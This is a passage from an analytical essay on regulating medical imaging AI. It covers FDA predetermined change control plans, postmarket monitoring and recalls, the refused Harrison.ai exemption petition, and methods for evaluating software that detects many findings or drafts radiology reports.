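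The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August 2025. The main change was to the definition of AI. The 2024 version had taken its definition from an executive order that the government later revoked, and the new version uses one from a statute. The structure of the plans is the same.

### The parts of a plan

In the **description of modifications**, the company lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping these to a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The company also states how often it expects to update the software, whether a person or the software itself will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that companies set clear limits on them.

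Suitable changes include retraining the software to make it more accurate, adding compatible scanners, and improving results for a patient group the device already covers. The intended use must stay the same.

**Modification protocol.** This part explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- collecting new data and keeping test scans away from the developers
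- retraining, including which parts of the software may change and what triggers it
- evaluating performance against acceptance limits set in advance
- releasing the update, informing users and monitoring the results

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Without the comparison to the original, small losses in performance could accumulate over many updates, as they can over a chain of predicates.

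In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias, and explains how its tests control those risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

### A plan for the nodule detector

Suppose the manufacturer of a nodule detector wants to add support for scanners from a fourth maker, D, and retrain the network every year. The figures below are invented because the FDA sets no standard limits.

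| | Adding maker D | Retraining each year |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | 150 patients with a nodule scanned on maker D's machines, and 150 on the existing makers' | 400 new patients with a nodule, at least 65 for each scanner maker |
| Comparison | Sensitivity on maker D's scans against sensitivity on the others | New version against the original and latest versions, on the same scans |
| Limit for sensitivity | No more than 10 percentage points lower | No more than 4 points lower overall, and 10 for each maker |
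| Limit for false marks | At most 0.2 more per scan | At most 0.2 more per scan, overall and for each maker |

The test scans come from hospitals that supply no training data, and three radiologists set the reference standard, as they did for the original product. The company must show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity lies above the limit.

Both versions read the same scans in the yearly test, so only the patients on whom they disagree affect the difference. If the old version alone finds the nodule in b patients, the new version alone finds it in c, and n is the number of patients with a nodule, the lower end of the interval is approximately

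(c − b)/n − 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

Suppose the new version finds 20 nodules that the original missed and misses 12 that the original found. With 400 patients, its sensitivity is 2 points higher and the interval starts at −0.8 points, above the limit of −4. But among the 65 patients scanned on maker B's machines, it finds only one extra nodule and misses six that the original found. That group's interval starts at −15.4 points, so the update fails. Under the FDA's guidance, the company should record the failure and not release the update unless it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan and test again.

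Adding maker D requires more patients for the same limit because the two groups of scans come from different people. If the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups, the company needs about 140 patients in each for an 80% chance of passing. Its impact assessment should also cover how the two changes interact, since maker D's scans will enter the next year's training data and could alter results on the other machines.

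The label states that the device has a PCCP. After each update, the company adds to the label the current accuracy for each scanner maker, a summary of the data behind the change and a version history. It adds maker D only once the released version includes that change, because the FDA considers it misleading to list changes the company has not yet made. If the device must carry a unique device identifier, a new version also needs a new one.

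In its guidance, the FDA asks whether a company will have criteria for returning to an earlier version, but does not require them. In this plan, the company first releases each update to three hospitals for a month. It restores the old version if the share of scans with marks changes by more than five percentage points at any of the three without a clear explanation. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends staged releases where appropriate, along with stopping or rollback rules set in advance.

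If the company wanted the detector to score how likely each nodule is to be cancer, it would need a new submission, however accurate the scores were. The FDA gives a similar example of software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays and is changed to detect collapsed lungs as well. Even a listed change can fall outside the plan if the company departs from the protocol, for instance by using one radiologist instead of three to set the reference standard. The company would then probably need a new 510(k). Releasing the update without one would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seek to have it seized.

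### An update made under a real plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes the manufacturer's staff, describes how the company updated the software under a PCCP. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If this information is missing, the software uses version 1.

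The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 found 37 of those cases and version 1 found 34, a difference in sensitivity of 3.6 percentage points (confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1). Specificity was 88.0% for version 2 and 86.6% for version 1. The update passed because the plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on either measure.

This is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but weak evidence that it is better. The limit was also generous, since a loss of 10 percentage points from a sensitivity of 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 found. The company had already tested version 1 on the same 300 patients. Their data was not used for training, but the FDA discourages reusing test cases after further training. New patients would have made the result more convincing.

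### How many devices have plans, and what the public can read

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found a PCCP for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised across all specialties from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers see the low uptake as a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

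*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 devices with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) among 1,080 radiology authorisations, about 3%. Twenty-two of the 34 were cleared in 2025, so the number is growing quickly. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* found that 12 AI authorisations across all specialties mentioned a PCCP in that quarter. Carey reports that the FDA also recommended PCCPs to Harrison.ai when it refused the company's petition.

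The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Dabek and colleagues checked for similar information:

| Element | Share of plans for which it was reported |
|---|---:|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

The radiology review used a stricter eight-point scale, which also covered data quality and monitoring. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with an average of 5. The review concludes that the summaries lack continuous monitoring and thresholds that would trigger retraining, although it gave three devices credit for some monitoring in its detailed scores. The gap is partly due to the FDA, whose list of recommended contents for public summaries does not include monitoring. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's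 database was also inconsistent with the device's own summary, so finding out which products have a plan can take some work.

### Changes under European law

In the EU, an update may count as a "significant change" under the MDR and require a new conformity assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, report that manufacturers often leave their models unchanged after sale because of the cost and paperwork.

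It is unclear which software changes count as significant. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the MDCG's guidance on significant changes covers only products still on sale under the older directives. Manufacturers of devices certified under the MDR mostly have to work out how to handle changes through their quality systems and with their notified bodies. Manufacturers of the older products have a strong reason not to retrain them, because a significant design change would end the transitional permission to sell them.

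The AI Act uses a different term, "substantial modification", and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after one. It exempts changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares this exemption with the American plans, since both involve describing future versions in advance. The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, whereas the FDA's guidance is more than 40 pages long.

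These AI Act rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and they do not change the MDR. A notified body could therefore accept yearly retraining as a planned change under the AI Act while the same update still counted as a significant change under the MDR. The Commission's proposed revision of the MDR would reduce this mismatch by adding PCCPs to Annex IX. Until then, the nodule detector's manufacturer might release an update in the United States while European hospitals wait for a notified body to review it or keep the old version.

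Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but point out that a plan covers only changes a company can foresee. Such a plan would not suit software that keeps learning without a fixed end point, and it may be hard to write for a product built on another company's foundation model.

### Do approved plans hide later versions?

When a device has a PCCP, its public summary gives test results for the version the FDA reviewed, but a hospital may be using a later one. The FDA does not intend to re-review changes made under the plan, even when the company later submits a new application for the device. Outside researchers may also find it hard to tell whether a published study covers the version now on sale.

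The FDA responds that it has already reviewed the plan's methods and limits. The company must still generate the information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its records. Competitors filing a 510(k) must compare their product with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan, so they cannot rely on an update that the agency has not seen. Once the FDA clears a later 510(k) that includes those changes, the updated device can serve as a predicate.

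The ordinary rules do not guarantee that the FDA reviews every change either, since a manufacturer can make a change without telling the agency if it judges the change minor. A company that finds each application too expensive may also leave a product unchanged even as its performance declines.

This is a good reason to let companies make planned changes, but a poor reason to keep the results from the public. The radiology review proposes making standardised public reporting a condition of authorising a plan. The FDA could also require companies to publish a short summary of each update, with the version number, the number of test cases and the results for each scanner maker and patient group. This would add little work, because companies must already run the tests and the FDA already recommends that they put current performance on the label.

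## Can monitoring after sale replace review before sale?

Companies that sell diagnostic software must monitor it for harm after the sale, but current systems would rarely detect that the software had begun to miss cancers. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai nevertheless asked the FDA to allow some products to be sold in the United States without a new 510(k) if their makers monitored them in use. The FDA refused in April 2026. Whether that was the right decision depends largely on what monitoring can detect.

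### What companies have to report

In the United States, a manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. It must also report any malfunction that would probably cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection. The reports go into MAUDE, the FDA's public incident database.

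*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A blood glucose meter and a machine that identifies microbes account for 594 of the reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in its own breakdown the four product codes with the most reports account for only 82%.

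Very few of the reports concern software that reads scans. Only one of the six product codes covered by Harrison.ai's petition appears in the breakdown, a code for triage software with two reports. The reports are also incomplete. None gives the location of the event, and 73% do not record whether a health professional filed the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

The EU's MDR requires manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. The definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm, so a missed diagnosis can count. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents and write periodic safety reports, every year for class IIb devices and at least every two years for class IIa. The public can't see these reports for diagnostic software, but it can see field safety notices, in which manufacturers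 tell users about corrections. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the notices from 18 European countries for 903 devices on the FDA's list and found 179 notices about 39 of them.

### Why a missed cancer seldom counts as a fault

A company that sells a detector with a stated sensitivity of 90% has told its customers to expect it to miss one tumour in ten. When it misses one, the program has run as designed, so it hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. If sensitivity at one hospital falls to 80%, each additional miss looks just like the expected ones. An incident report describes a single event, so it doesn't show that the rate of misses has risen.

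If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, it may come to light only when the patient develops symptoms, and the hospital will probably ask why the radiologist missed it. If only the software misses the tumour, the patient comes to no harm. The American College of Radiology (2026) explains that a radiologist who disagrees with the software rarely considers this serious enough to stop work and file a report, so the patient's record shows the radiologist's conclusion and the disagreement is not reported.

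Babic and colleagues add that the reporting categories suit AI poorly because regulators developed them for hardware such as stents and hip implants. A gradual loss of accuracy, or poor results in one group of patients, does not fit easily under "malfunction".

The FDA has been looking for better ways to monitor AI devices after sale. Its January 2025 draft guidance says manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing health care AI. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in use and how to detect and manage a decline. Neither the draft guidance nor the request for comment requires manufacturers to monitor their devices.

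### What recalls can and cannot tell

A software recall can be a correction rather than a removal from the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices from all specialties to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. They attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to functions that failed or ran late. Seventy-nine recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices generally, and 108 were still open when the study ended.

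The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues conclude that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Other counts are somewhat lower. Windecker and colleagues found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, and Lin and colleagues found them for 5.8% of the 691 devices in their review.

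Ren and colleagues used the same 903 devices as Windecker's team and also separated software from hardware.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information on a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The last two rows weaken the case against untested software. Scanners have many more parts that can fail than software does, they often reach the market on image-quality tests, without a clinical study, and large listed companies make many of them. The 2025 study did not adjust for hardware, which could explain much of both associations it found. When Ren's team adjusted for it, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical radiology device with hardware was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7%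 with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. These studies have not established that thin evidence leads to recalls, though it may well do so.

The low figure for software alone is not very reassuring either, because a company can recall a product only after somebody notices a fault. The public warning systems did not do well, because 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither MAUDE nor the European notices.

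### Hospital checks and registries

Hospitals can look for problems that incident reports miss. Slides published by the National Academies describe a tool, built in-house, that continuously tracked a commercial program for finding bleeding in the brain. The program's performance dropped rapidly after its use expanded to other hospitals, and the cause was still under investigation. Without this monitoring, the hospitals might have kept relying on the program.

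The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that lets participating sites compare their software's performance with national benchmarks. Its ARCH-AI programme recognises practices that introduce AI safely. Both are voluntary. Radiology providers in the United States receive no dedicated payment for checking or monitoring AI, so large hospitals may be able to absorb the cost, while most practices have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

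### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered detection software (CADe), diagnosis software (CADx), products that combine the two, and triage software (CADt). According to Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected product codes account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that, under the proposal, a company with one clearance for triage software could have sold further triage products without a 510(k). A clearance for any of the other three types of software would have let a company sell further products of all three types without one. A company with a clearance for software that finds tooth decay could therefore presumably have sold software that scores breast lesions without a new 510(k).

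The existing special controls would have stayed in force, so the company would still have needed proof that its CADx software helps radiologists. But it would have judged that proof itself. In return, it would have had to:

- monitor the product's performance under a plan
- let hospitals export the software's results
- make the instructions available inside the program
- supply only sites that train their users, who must be qualified to interpret the images without the software

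According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the notice that opened the petition to comment, a petition of this kind is legally considered granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days. This petition would therefore have been granted if the FDA had not responded by late April 2026.

### The case for the petition

Harrison.ai argues that American patients are missing out. Its article *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* reports a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and AI assistance with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. The article's source for both figures is the company's own petition.

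The first figure looks wrong. The American College of Radiology has a little over 40,000 members, including radiation oncologists and medical physicists, so the shortage would have to be larger than the college's entire membership. The figure closely matches the high end of a 2020 projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges, but that projection covered a group of specialties that also included pathology, neurology and psychiatry. There may still be a shortage of radiologists, but it is probably much smaller than the company claims.

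The 1% figure is harder to judge. Even if it is right, regulation may not be the main cause. According to the National Academies slides, hospitals can rarely bill for AI and struggle to show that it pays for itself.

The claim that fewer functions are available in America has better support. The petition reproduced a chart that the physician Keith Dreyer showed to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024, comparing the findings that AI could look for in the United States with those in Britain, the EU and Asia. Harrison.ai's nine US clearances cover 13 indications on chest X-rays and head CT, while the company describes systems that check for more than 100 findings at once. But more functions do not necessarily make patients healthier, and NICE has yet to recommend any of these products for chest X-rays.

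Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that other vendors were divided. Lunit argued that repeated applications from experienced companies add little safety and a lot of cost. Quibim also supported the petition, if it came with transparency and training requirements. RevealDx asked the FDA to reject it, even though its own CADx clearance would have made it eligible for the exemption. It pointed out that nobody had established how well monitoring works for these products.

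### What the critics would accept

Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the proposal. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA 2026) objected that success with one product is weak evidence about the next. Training a program on mammograms does not prepare it to assess lung nodules, and because so little monitoring is in place, dropping the 510(k) would leave almost no independent check. RSNA would rather keep the review and make PCCPs compulsory. It also wants companies to publish version histories and keep old versions accessible, and hospitals as well as vendors to report lapses in performance directly to the FDA.

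In its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, would limit any exemption from review before sale to clearly low-risk tools with a narrow use. The maker would have to test the product at several outside sites and publish results for subgroups. Software that affects important decisions would also need prospective evidence that patients benefit. Few products could meet these conditions now, so the proposal comes close to opposing exemptions altogether.

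The American College of Radiology took no firm position on the exemption, but listed ten changes it would want if the FDA granted it. The most important would tie the exemption more closely to a company's experience. A clearance for chest X-ray software would not cover chest CT, although one for chest CT could cover abdominal CT. Companies would publish a description of each product and its monitoring results, because an exempt device would have no 510(k) summary. They could sell only to sites that had agreed to take part in an independent national registry. The FDA would audit the companies' monitoring and be ready to withdraw the exemption.

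The condition is sound, although the college has an interest in it because it runs such a registry. The college makes a weaker argument that the FDA could rely on standalone accuracy instead of requiring reader studies if only qualified doctors may use the software. A radiologist who can read a scan without help can still rely too much on the software, and standalone tests don't measure this.

### Why the FDA refused

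The FDA answered on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. It may exempt a class II device if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness, and it generally considers four criteria:

- The device type has no significant history of false claims or inherent risks.
- The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
- Users would readily detect a change that affects safety before it caused harm, or the change would not materially increase the risk.
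- Changes are unlikely to put the device in a different class.

The petition did not meet them, according to *FDA in Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The agency also argued that it had no legal power to grant the request (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026).

The central objection was that a 510(k) clearance does not certify a company's competence or methods. In the letter's words, as Carey quotes them, the holder may not "even ha[ve] experience with" the processes behind the cleared device. Those processes also don't transfer easily from one disease to another, because the company needs different scans, a different reference standard and people who understand a different clinical workflow. Detection and diagnosis also require different tests, so the FDA rejected the idea that a clearance for one could substitute for a clearance for the other.

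The petition argued that radiologists would easily notice a loss of accuracy by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition is often unknown until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. This reply is the strongest part of the refusal because it applies to both experienced and inexperienced companies.

The agency also noted that it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code, in each case partly over performance testing. This evidence is more open to interpretation, because a hold may mean that the software performed badly, that the study was poorly designed, or that the company left out an analysis it could supply in a week. Harrison.ai replies in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that if every applicant fails at first, the requirements themselves need another look. The holds could reflect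 problems with both the applications and the requirements. The FDA could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often a hold led to a changed product, a new study or a narrower intended use. Harrison.ai has asked it to track how often intended uses are narrowed.

The agency pointed companies to PCCPs and early meetings instead. Harrison.ai welcomes PCCPs but says they don't address its main complaint, the cost of the evidence for each new function. It now wants the agency to rely mainly on standalone tests rather than reader studies, and to accept foreign data more widely. The request about foreign data is more persuasive, provided the foreign patients and scanners resemble American ones.

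### What monitoring would have to deliver

Monitoring needs enough confirmed cases to reveal a problem quickly. If S₀ is the sensitivity on the label and S₁ the lower sensitivity in use, the number of diseased cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall is roughly

n = (1.96 × √(S₀(1 − S₀)) + 0.84 × √(S₁(1 − S₁)))² / (S₀ − S₁)²

Confirming a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would take 86 cancers. A hospital that screens 10,000 people a year, 0.5% of whom have cancer, sees 50 cancers a year and would need about 21 months. In that time, the software would miss about 17 cancers instead of nine. Fifty such hospitals in a registry could confirm the fall in less than two weeks, but only if the problem affected all of them. A fault linked to one hospital's scanner would still take that hospital nearly two years to confirm.

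The count also requires knowing which patients have cancer. Missed cancers can take months or years to appear, so a registry has to link scans to later diagnoses, including those made elsewhere. Comparing the software with the radiologist's report is much quicker but can mislead. The registry would record a success when both miss a tumour, and a false alarm when only the software flags the scan, even if the patient has cancer. In LungIMPACT, this would have counted as false alarms the flagged X-rays of 53 lung cancer patients, which radiologists had reported as normal.

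Someone must then act on the results. Under the petition, each company would have assessed its product's risk and decided what monitoring was proportionate, and the FDA found no mechanism by which it could evaluate individual plans. A credible plan would set the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, as a PCCP does, and state when the company must withdraw a version. An independent body would hold the data, broken down by version, threshold and scanner, and hospitals would need to be paid for supplying it.

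Even very good monitoring can detect a bad product only after it has failed some patients, while a test on stored scans can reveal the same weakness before anyone's care depends on the product. The FDA was therefore right to insist on review before sale for a new diagnostic product.

Review before sale has limits too. Older detection software for mammograms was in class III, and hospitals adopted it widely. A large 2015 analysis, cited by the National Center for Health Research, found that the software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the rate of cancers found, and that some radiologists had lower sensitivity when they used it. Researchers discovered this by studying routine screening after the software had been in use for years.

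Regulators should therefore add monitoring to the review before they consider using it to replace any of the review. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data, which would give companies a strong reason to join a registry. Regulators could also test the registry without risk to patients, by secretly altering a copy of its data so that the software appears to miss more cancers and timing how long the registry takes to detect the change. If it reliably did so within weeks, including for small hospitals and less common scanners, regulators would have a reasonable case for letting companies add closely related functions with a lighter review.

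## How should software that covers many findings or drafts reports be reviewed?

A program that looks only for a collapsed lung gives one answer per X-ray, so its maker can compare each answer with the reference standard and report a sensitivity and a specificity. This method takes a lot of work when a program checks for dozens of findings. It doesn't work for a program that writes the report, because there is no single answer to score. The FDA has cleared programs that check for one finding and programs that check for many, but it is still asking for advice on how to review programs that write reports.

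### Many findings, few cases of each

A reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity requires about 140 positive cases of each finding. For a program that checks chest X-rays for 100 findings, that would mean 14,000 positive X-rays if each showed only one finding. Some show several, so the test set can be smaller, but rare findings are still hard to collect. If a finding appears on one X-ray in 2,000, the manufacturer has to search about 280,000 X-rays to find 140 examples.

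False alarms also add up. If the specificity is s for each of k findings, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a healthy patient's X-ray is

1 − s^k

If software has a specificity of 99% for each finding and its errors are independent, the share of patients with at least one false alarm, among those who have none of the findings, is 1% when it checks for one finding and 63% when it checks for 100. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on the same difficult images, so fewer patients would have one. A hospital cannot calculate this share from the figures for each finding, so the manufacturer should report it separately.

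A manufacturer can reduce the number of tests by grouping findings. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, for example, marks four categories: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities of the central chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. The company announced the product's 510(k) clearance in September 2026, and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model. The foundation model may help DeepHealth add functions faster, but the software still outputs a set of marks, so the usual tests for detection software (CADe) apply.

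However, grouping can hide a weakness. In a hypothetical test of the last category, the software finds 171 of 180 collections of fluid and 12 of 20 collapsed lungs. Sensitivity is 91.5% for the category but 60% for collapsed lungs, the more urgent problem. A regulator could allow grouping for minor findings and require separate results for any finding that needs treatment within hours.

### Cleared or only designated

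Several companies have announced that the FDA granted their report-drafting software Breakthrough Device Designation, which is for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The designation gives the company more contact with the FDA and priority in review, but not permission to sell the device.

| Company | Product | Status |
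|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth | Marks four categories of findings on chest X-rays | 510(k) clearance, announced September 2026 |
| Radiology Partners | Cognita CXR, drafts chest X-ray reports | Designation, March 2026 |
| Aidoc | First Read, drafts chest X-ray reports | Designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai | Drafts reports from images, earlier reports and the patient's history | Designation, November 2026 |

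The dates for Cognita and First Read come from Intelligibberish's *First Radiology Generative AI Gets FDA Breakthrough Designation* (2026) and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai states that its drafting software is for investigational use only and that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. That figure probably understates a device's chances of authorisation, since it presumably includes devices designated too recently for their makers to have finished testing.

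Whether the FDA has cleared any generative AI depends on what counts as a generative AI device. In September 2026 MedTech Dive, like Mesko, reported that no marketed device used generative AI in a way the agency regulates. But according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 that includes a large language model. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. Software that drafts reports has no such protocol, so UpDoc's clearance is a weak precedent for it.

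### Why a report has no single score

A drafted report can leave out a tumour or describe one that isn't there. It can also put a real finding on the wrong side, understate its size, or call it "unchanged" when the patient has no earlier scan. Software that reads old reports, as Harrison.ai's does, could also repeat a finding that has since healed. Some of these errors matter much more than others, but a simple count would give a missed cancer the same weight as a missed old rib fracture.

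Comparing a drafted report's wording with a radiologist's report is not enough to show whether the draft is correct. "There is no pneumothorax on the left" and "There is a pneumothorax on the left" share six of their seven words but have opposite meanings. Two good reports can also have few words in common.

Radiologists can judge the drafts instead, but this is slow and they sometimes disagree. In slides on scoring generated text, the FDA discusses having a second AI model do some of the judging under human oversight. This makes larger tests possible, but validating the second model is a burden, and the FDA also warns of leakage between models. For example, if both models were trained on the same reports, the second might miss the drafting model's typical mistakes.

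Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, has proposed having people audit such a judge, with a target of more than 95% acceptance. The manufacturer should also measure what share of serious errors the judge catches. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, a judge that approves every draft will miss every error but still agree with the radiologists 98% of the time.

The same input can also produce different text each time, as the FDA noted in an earlier background paper. If a serious error appears in 5% of the drafts for a particular X-ray, a single run has a 5% chance of revealing it. Twenty runs have a 64% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%.

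### Do radiologists catch the errors?

Makers of drafting software rely on the radiologist to correct the text before signing it. The published results give more information about speed than about how well radiologists make these corrections.

In a pilot reader study, Harrison.ai found that its draft reports cut reporting time by 49% (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In a separate internal validation covering 14 important findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist reading alone had missed. This second result measures only possible gains, not abnormalities that radiologists might overlook because the draft omits them. For example, if a radiologist alone finds 900 of 1,000 abnormalities and the draft contains 63 of the other 100, using the draft could add up to 63 findings. But if the draft also omits 90 of the 900, and the radiologist then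 overlooks a third of those, the net gain falls to 33, even if the radiologist accepts every correct addition.

Researchers at Northwestern University tested a drafting model in routine work by comparing about 12,000 X-ray readings that used it with the same number that did not (Huang et al., 2025). Documenting a reading took an average of 160 seconds with the model and 189 seconds without it, a reduction of 15.5%. Reviewers compared 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. This suggests that the model did not greatly reduce accuracy, but if each group had 400 reports, an increase in serious errors from 8 to 16 would not have been statistically significant.

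Neither result separates the quality of the draft from the quality of the checking. If e is the share of drafts with a serious error, and c is the share of those errors that radiologists catch, the share of signed reports with an error from the draft is

e × (1 − c)

A more accurate drafting model can lead to less accurate final reports if radiologists come to trust it and catch fewer of its errors. If 5% of drafts contain errors and radiologists catch 80% of them, 1% of final reports still contain a drafting error. If a better model makes errors in only 3% of drafts but radiologists catch just 60%, that share rises to 1.2%.

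A manufacturer can measure the catch rate by planting errors in drafts for stored scans, for instance by deleting a nodule or adding a fluid collection. The errors should be rare, or the readers will become unusually alert. If 20 radiologists each read 200 drafts, and 5% of all the drafts contained a planted error, they would face 200 errors. If they caught 160, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 74% to 85%, assuming the errors were independent. The radiologists should also read comparable scans without drafts, since they make mistakes on their own.

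### The FDA's two risk axes

The FDA set out its ideas in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's web page, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set expectations for applications. The paper contains 26 numbered questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

The FDA would place each function on two axes. The activity axis describes how independently the software acts and has four levels:

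- non-directive information, such as a risk score
- information that directs the user towards an action
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis is the severity of the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples put advice on treating poison ivy low on the grid and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain much higher, though both only provide information. The FDA would look at the substance of the output, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

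The FDA has not published a placement for a chest X-ray drafter. The table shows how the axes might apply to four versions.

| Version | Likely activity level | Why an error matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible findings, and the radiologist writes the report | Non-directive | The radiologist may overlook what the list omits |
| Drafts a report with advice on follow-up, and the radiologist signs it | Action-directing | The radiologist may accept a wrong finding or recommendation |
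| Shows the draft to an emergency doctor before a radiologist reads the scan | Action-directing | The doctor may treat or discharge the patient first |
| Issues reports on apparently normal scans alone | Autonomous | Nobody checks for a missed disease |

All four versions could contribute to a death, because any of them could miss a collapsed lung. They therefore differ little on the consequences axis and mainly on the activity axis. Their placement on the activity axis is debatable, too. A company could call the second version non-directive because it only drafts text, while a critic could call it supervised action because the text becomes the medical record.

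How well users can check the output also matters. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need stricter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. Many emergency doctors would be less able than a radiologist to compare the draft with the X-ray, which is a good reason to require more evidence for the third version than for the second.

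Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The grid also does not settle which functions count as devices. That question is easier to answer for software that drafts X-ray reports, because the decision-support exclusion from the device definition does not cover software intended to analyse medical images.

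### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach because testing every combination of input and output would be impractical. The approach is similar to how medical schools test a sample of a student's knowledge and skills, then supervise the new doctor's work.

The first part is benchmarking, which means running large sets of test cases without involving patients. The manufacturer would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, not just the foundation model inside it. The FDA proposes ten elements, and each manufacturer would use those that suit its device. The table applies six of them to the drafter.

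| Element | A possible test for the drafter |
|---|---|
| Recognising and escalating emergencies | Does a collapsed lung appear prominently in the draft? |
| Staying within scope | Does the software decline to report on an X-ray of a knee? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Does it describe a faint shadow as uncertain? |
| Measurement | Is the stated size of a nodule correct? |
| Reproducibility | Do repeated runs on one scan give the same findings? |
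| Subgroup performance | Are errors equally common in women and men? |

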